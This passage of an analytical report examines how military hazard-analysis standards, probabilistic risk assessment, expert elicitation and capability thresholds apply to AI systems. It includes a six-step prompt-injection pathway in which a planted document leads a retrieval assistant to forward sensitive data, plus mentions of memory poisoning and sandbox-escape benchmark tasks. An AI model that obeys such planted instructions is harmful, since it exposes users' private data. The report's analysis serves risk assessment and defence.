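In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (2021), Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards kept the categories and the matrix. They found no gap in the method for identifying which functions matter, because a function's severity, control category and index are the same whether or not it uses machine learning. But Index 1 requires code-level analysis, including tests that show how each condition in a decision affects the outcome, and they thought this would likely be impossible for a learned function.

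Their main answer is to give the function less authority. Under their strict reading of the standard, category 3 is the best available for software that controls hardware or supplies safety-critical information when a failure could be catastrophic. Moving to category 3 changes the index from 1 to 2 and removes the code analysis. A team should document whether a person or conventional technology could check the function and, if not, explain its limitations.

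Nagy and Sivapragasam also added a test for which functions need special treatment. A function gets one point if developers build it from approximated data, such as simulations, and another if they build it from a sample of a larger population. One point is enough to qualify. The team must then explain why ordinary code could not do the job and answer questions about the training data. Some of these questions are about what would happen if the messages reaching the algorithm were corrupted, and whether the developers could find enough realistic examples of corruption to train on. Most of the questions call for explanations and there is no pass mark, so two reviewers could accept very different answers.

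The Navy team tried the method on an invented program in which two robots ride part of the way on pickup trucks, then walk to a recipient and deliver hazardous packages at the same moment. Giving a package to the wrong person counts as a Catastrophic mishap. The robots recognise the recipient from the side with a neural network trained largely on synthetic images. The team based the technology on existing naval research. It had finished only the design analysis, and implementation was still under way. The exercise shows that engineers can fill in the forms, but it gives no evidence that doing so prevents mishaps.

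Nagy (2022), in *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems*, developed the questions into a plan that a military buyer could write into a contract. The project was still the same fictional delivery service, but by then it had software and a simulation to generate training data. Nagy's slides list fourteen level-of-rigor tasks, and four to nine of them are used in each of five stages: requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing. Green (2023) writes in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* that how much confidence a team needs determines which tasks apply.

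The 2022 plan shifts much of the scrutiny from code to data. Nagy calls confidence in the training data the "Achilles heel" of buying an AI system, because no official guidance covered how much data is enough or whether synthetic data is acceptable. One question in the plan is whether a training set that records altitude only as "high" could lead the system to a wrong decision.

#### The Army

In 2024, the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command proposed changing more of the process. Mutuel's briefing, *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, reported that the office had begun updating its software safety regulation. The process includes the criteria for severity and control authority, the choice of level of rigor and the assessment of defects, and the update would adapt the steps that AI affects. The briefing contains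 no new matrix, so nobody can yet work out what index a given model would receive.

It does include a finer scale of autonomy, with two grades at each of three levels. Level 1 is assistance to a human, level 2 is teamwork between human and AI, and level 3 is advanced automation. A person can override the AI's decisions at 3A but not at 3B. The office expected systems up to 3A to be put forward for release to soldiers. Even with an override, these systems could still need the most demanding analysis under the current matrix, because an AI that acts by itself while a person can still stop it resembles category 2, which has index 1 when the stakes are catastrophic.

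Mutuel also recommends supplementing the existing analyses with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which is used to find control actions that would be unsafe in a particular context. At the waterworks, an analyst would ask what happens if the model fails to order chlorine, orders it when it should not, orders it too early or late, or keeps it flowing for too long. This can reveal hazards that arise even when every component works as designed. The Army office applied STPA to future vertical lift, its programme for new military aircraft, and reports that the analysis found missing interfaces and produced new test cases. This trial did not test the new AI criteria. Mutuel calls such methods "an avenue but not a complete solution."

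A separate U.S. Army briefing also lists a level of autonomy, a criticality index and levels of rigor for AI as work still to be done.

#### The standard itself

The Air Force drafted an 882F in January 2021, shortly before the Pentagon decided to set up the working group that is now reviewing the standard. Green quotes the draft's cover letter, which called 882E's guidance on machine learning and AI "woefully lacking" and pointed out that software hazard analysis had long assumed deterministic software. The draft included AI in the software safety process and defined some tasks for contractors, but its AI criticality matrix and index were unfinished. Green was giving personal views, not the Department's.

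The working group's technical team started its own search for gaps on 31 May 2023, and Hales reported that the team expected to need two or three months. It eventually listed 62 gaps, each with a priority and a broad corrective action. The briefing by DeLuca and Vega does not itemise them, so it is unclear how many concern AI. Some probably do, since Mutuel lists AI among the topics for 882F and the group's specialist members include the Pentagon's chief AI office. The review examined the text of the standard and did not test a new method on any system.

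The software rules in section 4.4 have not changed. Hales lists no changes to them in the 2023 edition. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex uses its own software criticality matrix in its May 2026 rules.

### Analysing weights as if they were code

All these adaptations face the same objection, which is that the level of rigor depends on engineers being able to learn what software will do by reading it. In a conventional dosing program, they can find the line that opens the valve, trace it to a written requirement and test every condition that leads to it. A language model's code mostly describes how to multiply and combine large arrays of numbers, and it is the same code whether the model recommends a safe dose or a fatal one. The difference comes from billions of learned weights, none of which corresponds to a rule about chlorine. A team could therefore complete an analysis of every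 line of code and still know almost nothing about the hazard.

Of the other required analyses, architecture analysis carries over most easily, because engineers can still examine how the model connects to the valve, the sensors and the operator. Requirements analysis is harder, because the waterworks can specify a maximum dose but not the right response to every message an operator might type. Design analysis might cover the choice of training data and method, which influence the model's behaviour, but no one can work out what the model will do by examining them.

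The difficulty is therefore greatest at index 1 and smallest at index 4. Testing, the only task at index 4, works for a learned model much as it does for other software. Evidence from civil aviation fits this pattern. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) compared machine learning with DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, whose levels run from A for catastrophic failures to E for no safety effect. It found that a machine-learning system could meet the limited set of objectives for level D, despite major incompatibilities with the standard. This result is encouraging for minor functions but gives little support for using the same approach where a failure would kill people.

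Moving a function from index 1 to index 2, as Nagy and Sivapragasam suggest, does not remove the problem either, because index 2 still requires analysis of the architecture and design. They list as an open question what such analysis means when "even the developer has limited understanding on how the neural network works". The better argument for the move is that it adds a safeguard engineers can analyse. For example, a mechanical limit on the chlorine valve works whatever command the model sends. This protection is strongest when a simple rule can separate safe actions from dangerous ones, and no comparable limit exists for a chatbot's medical advice.

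Analysing the training data instead of the code also has limits. The Navy team could inspect the 15,000 samples for the robots' route planner and might notice that a type of weather was missing. A general-purpose model learns from far more text than any team could read, and customers usually cannot see that text at all. Even someone who knew all the data could not tell from it alone what the model had learned.

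Other engineers have concluded that learned software needs separate rules. Devoid and Middendorf's *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems* calls for a specialised safety process for AI components. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) argues that certifiers should not treat machine-learning software as "classical" software.

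Until such rules exist, teams can follow 882E's existing procedure for analysis that nobody can do. They record the analysis as incomplete, and for a Catastrophic hazard with an autonomous agent the risk is then High. Someone senior can still accept the risk, but that person knows what is missing. Recording the gap is more honest than guessing at level E. The rating would become less useful if most AI agents were rated High, because the officials who sign could no longer tell the well-tested agents from the rest. Developers would also have a strong reason to declare a weak substitute equivalent to code analysis.

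An assessor would have to distinguish between those agents mainly by testing them, and testing a learned model usually produces a failure rate. The Department of Defense turned to authority and rigor to avoid depending on failure rates for software. Assessors need those rates again for functions that nobody can analyse by reading, and showing that a failure is rare takes millions of trials.

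## Probabilistic assessment and capability thresholds as alternatives

An assessor can divide the route to harm into steps and estimate each one, even when engineers cannot predict what a model will do by inspecting it and cannot run enough trials to measure a rare failure. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, by Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, does this with a method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use for accidents too rare to count.

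Instead, AI developers mostly identify a very bad outcome, test whether a model could help cause it, and require safeguards if it could, often without stating a probability.

### From a hazard to a risk level

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) starts with sequences of events. At a nuclear plant, engineers work out which sequences could damage the core and how likely each one is. They can use the failure rates of individual parts, but a language model has no parts with known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore still use sequences of events but ask for estimates in broad bands.

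The assessor begins with a list of 61 "aspects" of the system, including its capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, its access to tools and other resources, and the parts of society and nature that it could affect. The assessor imagines each aspect at its highest plausible level, holds everything else fixed, and looks for harms that become possible. These include harms from competence, such as a well-planned fraud, as well as harms from mistakes.

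More thorough versions of the assessment also cover pairs of aspects. There are 1,830 possible pairs, far fewer than the 36,176 combinations that Khlaaf's lists produce for a single application. At ten minutes each, assessing all the pairs would take about 300 hours.

A workbook helps assessors grade some aspects from 1 to 9, but not every grade is testable. On the scale for how well a system models the world, a tester could check level 3, where the system accurately simulates the direct consequences of its outputs, but nobody could check level 8, which extends to "abstract, transcendent or alternate planes of existence".

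The assessor then writes out a causal pathway from the aspect to the harm, working forwards from the system, backwards from the harm, or both. The final harm gets one of six severity levels.

| Severity level | Deaths | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Marginal but non-trivial | 1 or more | $10 million or more |
| 2 Tragic | 20 or more | $200 million or more |
| 3 Severe | 700 or more | $7 billion or more |
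| 4 Devastating | 40,000 or more | $40 billion or more |
| 5 Extreme | 3.5 million or more | $35 trillion or more |
| 6 Globally catastrophic | 500 million or more | $400 trillion or more |

The $40 billion at level 4 is probably a misprint for $400 billion, because levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 all equate one death with $10 million. The scale also has criteria for the environment, the economy, social disorder, relations between countries and job losses. For job losses, level 1 starts at 300 people out of work for a year or more. These thresholds seem to contain a misprint too, since level 4 starts at 12 million people and level 5 at only 15,000.

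The researchers set the boundaries for deaths by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (21, 34, 55, 89 and 144) and rounding. Each band is therefore wider than the one below it, which they say reflects how harm from AI can cascade through society. The sequence spaces the bands conveniently, but it does not come from data on AI harms.

Next, the assessor estimates the chance of that harm within a stated period, such as one year or five. Likelihood has nine levels, from 8 (most likely) to 0. A table converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9.

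| Likelihood level | Chance during the period | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 10 or more | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
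| 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 0 | Below 1 in 1 trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

PRA for AI also ends in a matrix, but its matrix handles rare disasters better than 882E's. It splits 882E's very wide probability level D into three, adds bands below one in a million, and separates a single death from mass death. Like any matrix, it can still rank risks in the wrong order. A near-certain accident that kills 19 people gets risk level 4, while a 1 in 1,000 chance of 700 deaths gets level 5, even though its expected death toll is lower.

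The scale also has a gap between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion. If an assessor thinks a model has a 1 in a billion chance of killing 500 million people, the nearest entries are risk level 6 and risk level 0.

### A poisoned document

Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate a pathway with an AI assistant that looks up documents before it answers. They describe it in six elements:

1. The source is the assistant's ability to take in outside documents by itself.
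2. The hazard is that an attacker could plant a document containing hidden instructions.
3. In the intermediate step, the assistant adds the document to its knowledge base.
4. The problem spreads when the assistant retrieves the document during a routine query and follows the instructions.
5. The assistant forwards sensitive data to someone who should not have it.
6. The harm is a breach of people's privacy and security.

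The researchers don't rate this example, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose that a company using the assistant has a 1 in 20 chance of receiving such a document within a year. If it does, there is a 30% chance that the assistant obeys the instructions, and a 1 in 50 chance that the resulting leak costs at least $10 million. The chance of the whole sequence is

$$0.05 \times 0.30 \times 0.02 = 0.0003$$

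The probability is 3 in 10,000, or likelihood level 5. With severity level 1, the risk level is 2. Under 882E's thresholds, a $10 million loss with the same probability would be 1D, a Serious risk. That loss is at the top of 882E's severity scale but at the bottom of PRA for AI's, because PRA for AI rates risks to society. A $5 million leak would be too small to appear on the PRA for AI scale.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also shows where a control would help, which a rating of "1D" alone does not. If the company tested the assistant and cut the 30% to 3%, the overall probability would fall by a factor of ten and the risk level would drop to 1.

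Now suppose 1,000 companies use the assistant. If attacks on them are independent, the chance of at least one $10 million leak in a year is about 26%, which raises the risk level to 4. If instead one poisoned document in a shared source would hit every company at once, the chance stays at 3 in 10,000 but the loss is $10 billion, which is severity level 3 and again gives a risk level of 4. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors consider this kind of correlation explicitly, whereas 882E's matrix does not prompt them to look for it.

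When assessors in a team disagree, they compare their reasons, revise their estimates and record the highest. The summary for decision-makers shows the highest risk level in each group of aspects, so that milder scenarios don't dilute the worst one. But a maximum doesn't add risks together, so an assessor can still lower the rating by splitting one hazard into many. A team that explores more scenarios can also give the same system a higher rating. Comparisons between systems are therefore fair only if the assessments were equally thorough.

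The method also lacks the military matrix's most useful feature, which is tying risk levels to decisions. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest that high risk levels could trigger monitoring, mandatory mitigations or a halt to deployment, but they don't say which levels call for which response or who decides. They acknowledge that the estimates are subjective and may not be perfectly reproducible. They defend the method's breadth by saying they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

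### Asking experts for the missing numbers

The 1 in 20 and 1 in 50 in the example could come from structured expert elicitation, in which specialists estimate separately, see each other's reasons, and then revise their estimates.

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate a probability of this kind from a model's test results. Their scenario was a criminal group's attack on a large US company. It had six components: the number of attackers, the number of attempts, three steps that each had to succeed, and the damage. They studied only one of the steps, creating and deploying malware. Professional forecasters in another study had put the chance of success without AI at 25%.

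The researchers used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises with known solving times for the fastest human team. They chose five exercises of increasing difficulty and, for each, asked the experts how likely the attackers would be to succeed with a model that could solve that exercise but nothing harder.

The researchers invited twenty experts, of whom eleven accepted and seven answered every question. They excluded two of the seven for misunderstanding the question. The experts worked in two groups and followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which does not require consensus. Each exercise lasted 15 minutes: seven and a half to read and make a first estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

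| Hardest exercise the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A's final estimates | Group B's final estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing a malicious script | 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| Exploiting a flaw in a network tool | 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| Getting past a filter on Python commands | 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| Escaping a restricted Python environment | 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
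| Getting past a web firewall | 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

The estimates for the last three exercises come from only five people, three in Group A and two in Group B. Group A thought that a model this capable would greatly help criminals with limited skills. Group B thought that isolated exercises are weak evidence about real malware, which involves many connected problems. The experts agreed on what the model could do, so more exercises of the same kind would not settle their disagreement about what that meant outside the test. Murray and colleagues therefore recommend studies that directly measure how much a model helps people.

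Discussion made estimates converge within each group but not between groups. One member of Group A raised an estimate from 40% to 55% after talking to colleagues who had said 55% and 60%. In the other group, the same person might have lowered it. Some participants also felt tempted to raise their estimate each time because the exercises always got harder.

By the standards of a risk matrix, though, the gap between the groups is small. Every estimate in the table is above 10%, where 882E's level A starts, and the two groups' answers to the last question differ by a factor of about two, which is much narrower than the matrix's bands. But errors multiply here, as they did for the chatbot's injury rate. If the estimates for all six components were off by a factor of two in the same direction, the total risk would be off by a factor of 64.

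A larger study from some of the same researchers suggests that other components are harder to agree on. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks. Each one estimates yearly damage as

$$\text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

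Modest increases in several factors can multiply into a large increase in total harm. Suppose 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises these figures to 120 groups, 15 attempts, 3% and $1.2 million, no factor grows by more than half, but the expected damage rises to $64.8 million. A hazard log that recorded only the chance of success would miss most of that increase.

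Nine cybersecurity experts gave two rounds of estimates for one of the nine models, with a discussion between rounds. Their estimates varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder, and they disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. One reason is that a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit. A panel that agrees on how often attacks succeed may therefore still disagree widely about the risk.

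Murray and colleagues combined the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from an expert's stated range and multiplies the values. This produces a range of possible losses instead of a single code. In seven of the nine risk models, AI systems available at the time increased the estimated risk. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, but publish them to help experts pinpoint their disagreements.

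This work takes a lot of experts' time. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, explains that a risk model often has tens of parameters, each needing an estimate at five levels of AI capability. With 30 parameters, each expert would have to make 150 estimates per round and give a confidence interval for each.

Murray and colleagues therefore tried language models as simulated experts. The models' probability estimates closely followed the human ones. When estimating quantities, the models often predicted much less help from AI than the humans did, and they were less uncertain. A narrow range from a simulated panel is poor evidence that the answer is well known, especially if all its members run on the same model. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate such panels, cites earlier work in which language models' ratings of scenarios correlated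 only moderately with people's.

Elicitation can also spare assessors from choosing one severity category per hazard. Saeri and colleagues had each expert in their Delphi study spread probability across all five severity levels for each risk. An assessor could do the same for the agent that pays invoices, giving most of the probability to $10,000 errors and a little to the $50 million error, instead of picking one of four defensible codes.

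Organisations that use AI but don't develop it rarely have a panel of specialists, and many still rate likelihood and impact. The Australian government's *Inherent risk assessment*, part of a tool for assessing AI projects, has staff rate both for each category of risk. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) keeps the two axes but replaces overall guesses with 64 factors that an organisation can check. To judge the likelihood of bias, for example, staff look at whether anyone has tested for it, how diverse the affected population is, and how often bias incidents have occurred before. Two assessors are more likely to agree on such facts than on a letter rating for likelihood. But the method then adds up the scores, which does not produce a probability.

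### Thresholds based on capability

OpenAI helped write the 2022 matrix for Codex, but its later *Preparedness Framework* uses capability thresholds instead. The April 2025 edition defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and describes capabilities that could lead to harm on that scale. In cybersecurity, one way for a model to reach Critical, the highest level, is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026.

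OpenAI has fixed the matrix's severity and left out its probability. A Critical designation describes what a model can do, so it would be the same whether the company kept the model on an isolated computer or sold it to anyone who asked, even though the chance of an attack would be very different.

The approach still ties the rating to a decision. Under the 2025 edition, a model at the second-highest level, High, needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. This resembles 882E's level-of-rigor rules for software, which also do not use failure rates.

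In September 2026, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk of Claude Opus 5.5 as "low". Misalignment risk is the risk of harm from a model acting on aims its developers did not intend. The rating is a judgement about risk, because it depends on how likely the model is to act that way as well as on what it could do. But Anthropic's "low" differs from Low in 882E, which could never be assigned to a model whose misbehaviour might kill someone.

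Wisakanto and colleagues criticise developers' threshold policies for using coarse categories and for focusing on a few kinds of misuse and technical capability while neglecting harms that spread through society. They add that the policies lack measurable limits that would prevent loose interpretation, and mostly rely on the company's own evaluations. It is easier to show through testing that a model has a capability than that it lacks one, because the testers may not have found the right prompt or tools.

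Murray and colleagues add that a company that does not measure risk cannot know how much its safeguards reduce that risk. A filter that stops 90% of attacks and one that stops 99% could both count as the required safeguard, although the first lets through ten times as many attacks.

### What the EU's code accepts

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) combines the two approaches. Developers can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

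Developers who sign that chapter agree to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm for each systemic risk. They may express the result in words or numbers, as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another suitable format. The code's examples include a matrix entry that pairs an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact, and one that pairs a percentage range with a range of damage in euros. A single word such as "moderate" is also acceptable.

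Signatories must separately define risk tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The tiers must refer to model capabilities and can also include risk estimates. A company can therefore base that decision mainly on capability thresholds, and use a rough verbal rating to meet the duty to estimate probability.

Wisakanto and colleagues present PRA for AI as a way to carry out the risk analysis in the code's third draft. Their method would give a regulator much more to examine than a one-word risk rating, but the final code does not require that much detail.

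### Weaker than established safety practice?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) object to the thresholds themselves. They argue that Cold War risk analysis for nuclear systems established how much risk society would tolerate, and that safety-critical and defence systems must still meet such limits. In their view, AI companies and AI safety organisations have replaced established methods and terms with vaguer ones. They call this "safety revisionism" and say that it lowers the standards for military uses of AI and takes decisions about acceptable deaths away from democratic institutions.

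Wisakanto and colleagues cite a civil aviation requirement that catastrophic failures have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour, so an aircraft maker has to show that disaster is extremely unlikely. A capability threshold contains no comparable number, and a developer whose model falls below the threshold has shown only that its testers did not find a particular ability.

This objection is strongest where an AI model takes over a job that already has a safety limit. If a language model helps fly an aircraft or select military targets, its novelty does not justify more deaths than the system it replaces would cause. Testers would need about 3 billion failure-free flight hours to support the aviation figure by testing alone. Aircraft engineers can combine evidence about separate parts, but nobody can yet do that for a neural network. If the developer cannot show by any method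 that the model meets the limit, it is sensible to keep the model out of that job.

The objection is weaker for misuse. No regulator has set a tolerable yearly rate of AI-assisted cyberattacks or bioweapons, so developers have no established figure to meet. Attackers also adapt, so a rate measured last year is a poor guide to next year's. The evidence would not support a figure as precise as "1 in 10 million" for such a hazard.

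### When a probability cannot be defended

A threshold lets a developer commit to safeguards before anyone can estimate the risk well. Suppose a model might help someone cause a pandemic that kills 10 million people, and experts put the chance anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. The expected number of deaths is between 100 and 10,000. Strong safeguards are worthwhile at either end, so the developer doesn't have to wait for the experts to agree. Wisakanto and colleagues defend rough estimates on similar grounds, arguing that for global catastrophes, the scale of the harm and a plausible route to it matter more to a decision than a precise probability.

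A threshold is also easier to check than a forecast. Outside testers with access to the model can see whether it breaks into a well-defended system, but nobody can check within a year whether the chance of a major attack was 1 in 1,000. If good tests show that a model cannot perform a step that an attack depends on, the developer has a reason to rate an attack by that route as very unlikely without estimating the other steps.

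These advantages apply mostly before a model crosses the threshold. After that, the developer has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and nobody can judge that without some idea of how often people will try to misuse the model and how often the safeguards will fail. For a model with Astra's designation, the person approving its release would learn more from an estimate like the one for the poisoned document, with a range for each step, than from the word Critical.

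## How the ratings hold up when tested

The person who approves a model's release usually relies on someone else's rating, so it matters whether a second team would have reached the same one. To find out, researchers could have several assessors independently rate the same hazards using the same evidence, then compare the ratings. No published study is known to have done this with the 2022 or 2023 tables. The nearest evidence comes from AI studies that used other scales and from research on risk matrices outside AI.

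### Agreement between assessors

Raw agreement can be misleading. If two assessors each rate 90% of hazards Medium and the rest High, they will agree on about 82% of them even if they hand out the ratings at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the assessors agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two assessors agree on 92% of hazards, kappa is only 0.56. Weighted versions of kappa count close ratings as partial agreement. Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation are related measures that can handle more than two assessors.

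Three studies come fairly close to the test described above. *Farsight* (2024), about a tool that makes people more aware of harms while they prototype AI applications, had raters judge harms collected in a user study. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) had raters score threats to a payment protocol for AI agents. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) had psychiatrists rate language models' responses to invented mental-health prompts.

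| Study | Raters | Items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Farsight* | 7, with 3 assigned to each harm | 895 harms | Mean weighted kappa of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity |
| *Beyond the Mandate* | 8 | 25 threats | Weighted alpha of 0.80 for severity band (95% interval 0.52 to 0.98) |
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 | 360 responses, on eight factors | Intraclass correlations of 0.09 to 0.30 |

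The Farsight raters agreed with each other only slightly more than expected by chance. They chose one of four answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", to the statements "this harm is likely to happen" and "this harm is severe". Neither statement sets an exposure period or a threshold for "severe", so two raters could picture the same harm and still answer differently.

The payment-protocol raters agreed much more closely. They practised on two examples, then applied a fixed rubric, and the researchers worked out each severity band from their answers. Of 120 ratings, 111 matched the original assessor's band. This suggests that narrow questions give more consistent results than asking raters to pick a category directly. But 25 threats is a small sample, and threats to one protocol are probably easier to agree on than the social effects of a general-purpose model.

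Raters can also disagree when they share a rubric. The three psychiatrists had similar training and a calibrated rubric, yet all their correlations fell below 0.40, the usual minimum for acceptable reliability. They disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer could be fatal. Interviews showed that they followed different but coherent approaches, which put either safety, engagement with the patient or cultural context first. Some raters scored consistently higher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Averaging hides this kind of disagreement, since a 1 and a 5 average to 3, a score that neither psychiatrist would defend.

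The Codex tables set no lower limit on "direct harm" and assign no numbers to the probability letters, which makes them more like the Farsight statements than the payment rubric. Until someone tests the tables, it is safer to assume that raters using them would agree poorly, especially on emotional harm and discrimination.

Ratings from a large panel can still be uncertain. Saeri and colleagues report a mean probability of 21.5% for catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities, with a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval describes uncertainty in the panel's average, and individual experts' estimates could be much further apart. The experts had also read one another's reasons before giving their final answers, so those answers were not independent.

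### Expert rankings and reported incidents

Assessors can agree and still be wrong. In August 2026, *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* compared experts' ranking of 20 risks to language-model applications with a ranking based on reported incidents. (OWASP is a software security organisation.) Only 17 of the risks were measurable in the incident data. Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.20 and its interval included zero, so the agreement between the two rankings could be due to chance.

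| Risk | Experts' rank | Rank by incidents (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (hostile instructions in a model's input) | 1 | 12 (4–18) |
| Poisoning of an agent's stored memory | 4 | 16 (6–20) |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 (1–5) |
| Use of a model as a weapon | 17 | 8 (3–15) |

The comparison doesn't show which ranking is wrong. Misinformation is often public, while a company may never notice that someone has planted false information in its agent's memory. The experts may also have been thinking about attacks that are still rare. Most of the incident ranks are uncertain by ten or more places.

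### What the official ratings missed on a helicopter and a ship

The best-documented challenge to official ratings comes from conventional defence equipment. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), Nancy Leveson compared official risk assessments with STPA results for the UH-60MU, an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter, and for the positioning system of a new naval vessel. STPA looks for unsafe control actions as well as broken parts.

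The official Black Hawk assessment rated "loss of displayed flight state information" as catastrophic but improbable, which is 1E in 882E's terms. It relied on duplicate hardware and rigorous software development. Leveson objects that duplicates protect against wear, not against a design error that both copies share. Rigorous development doesn't help much either, in her view, because almost all software-related accidents come from flawed requirements. (882E's software tasks do include analysing requirements, but an analyst can still miss one that nobody wrote down.)

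The assessment also gave a relatively low likelihood to losing heading information, aircraft health information or communications. STPA produced realistic ways for every one of the supposedly improbable failures to happen, as well as hazards that the official assessment had left out:

- In poor visibility, the crew could lose several kinds of flight information at once. Each loss might be manageable alone, but together they could cause a crash.
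- The instruments could work as designed and still tell the pilots too little for them to counter the rotor's torque with the pedals.
- The blades could ice up without any failure of the auxiliary power unit, because the crew had not switched on its generator after losing a main one.

In 1994, a breakdown in communication between a Black Hawk crew, air controllers and F-15 pilots contributed to a friendly-fire accident. The official matrix also omitted that set of conditions.

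Leveson found similar gaps in the naval assessment. The vessel entered service based on the official ratings, without regard to the STPA results, and collided with a nuclear submarine within two months. She says the accident "sounds like" one of the scenarios STPA had identified, which is weaker evidence than a documented match.

Leveson calls her evidence anecdotal. She also developed STPA, and she doesn't report how many of its scenarios were false alarms. Calling a scenario "relatively likely" requires the kind of judgement she thinks people make badly. Her cases are good evidence that official ratings can omit plausible accidents, but they don't show that STPA gives more accurate probabilities.

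Leveson's first proposal is to rate hazards instead of individual failures, including hazards that arise when every part works. The military definitions already allow for this. Her more radical proposal is to replace likelihood with the strength of the available controls, for example:

1. Design can eliminate the cause, with high assurance.
2. Design can make the cause rarer or control it.
3. The system or its operators can detect the cause and limit its effects.
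4. Only training and procedures are available.

As controls on biased code generated by Codex, usage policies would rank fourth and blocking completions perhaps third. An assessor could assign these ranks without knowing a failure rate. But a hazard that arises daily and one that arises once a decade would get the same rating if their controls were equally strong. Few hazards of a learned model would qualify for the top rank, because nobody can yet show that training has eliminated a behaviour.

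Leveson had already used a more elaborate version for NASA. Experts scored the cost, difficulty and effectiveness of each mitigation, and her team combined these scores with severity using weighted averages, although she lists the difficulty of calculating with ordinal scales among the matrix's limitations. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), an MIT thesis she supervised, offers an STPA-informed alternative to 882E's matrix that also replaces probability with the effectiveness of mitigation. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson extends the criticism to fault trees and standard probabilistic risk assessment, which she says rest on incomplete assumptions about what causes accidents.

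The Farsight raters agreed no more closely on the severity of AI harms than on their likelihood, although Leveson considers severity easier to assess. Leveson's view is plausible for a helicopter crash.

### How people read a finished matrix

Even a correct rating can mislead its reader. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments with members of the British public. Participants read about one or two imaginary flood risks at a time, so the experiments tested how people understand ratings, not how they assign them.

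In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grew with the risk, or a paragraph of text. Those with the standard matrix averaged 6.8 out of 8 on basic questions, such as which risk was more likely. On harder comparisons, such as which of two risks had fallen more, they averaged 7.6 out of 18. The text group averaged 7.2, and the difference was not statistically significant. The logarithmic group did slightly better than the text group, averaging 7.75.

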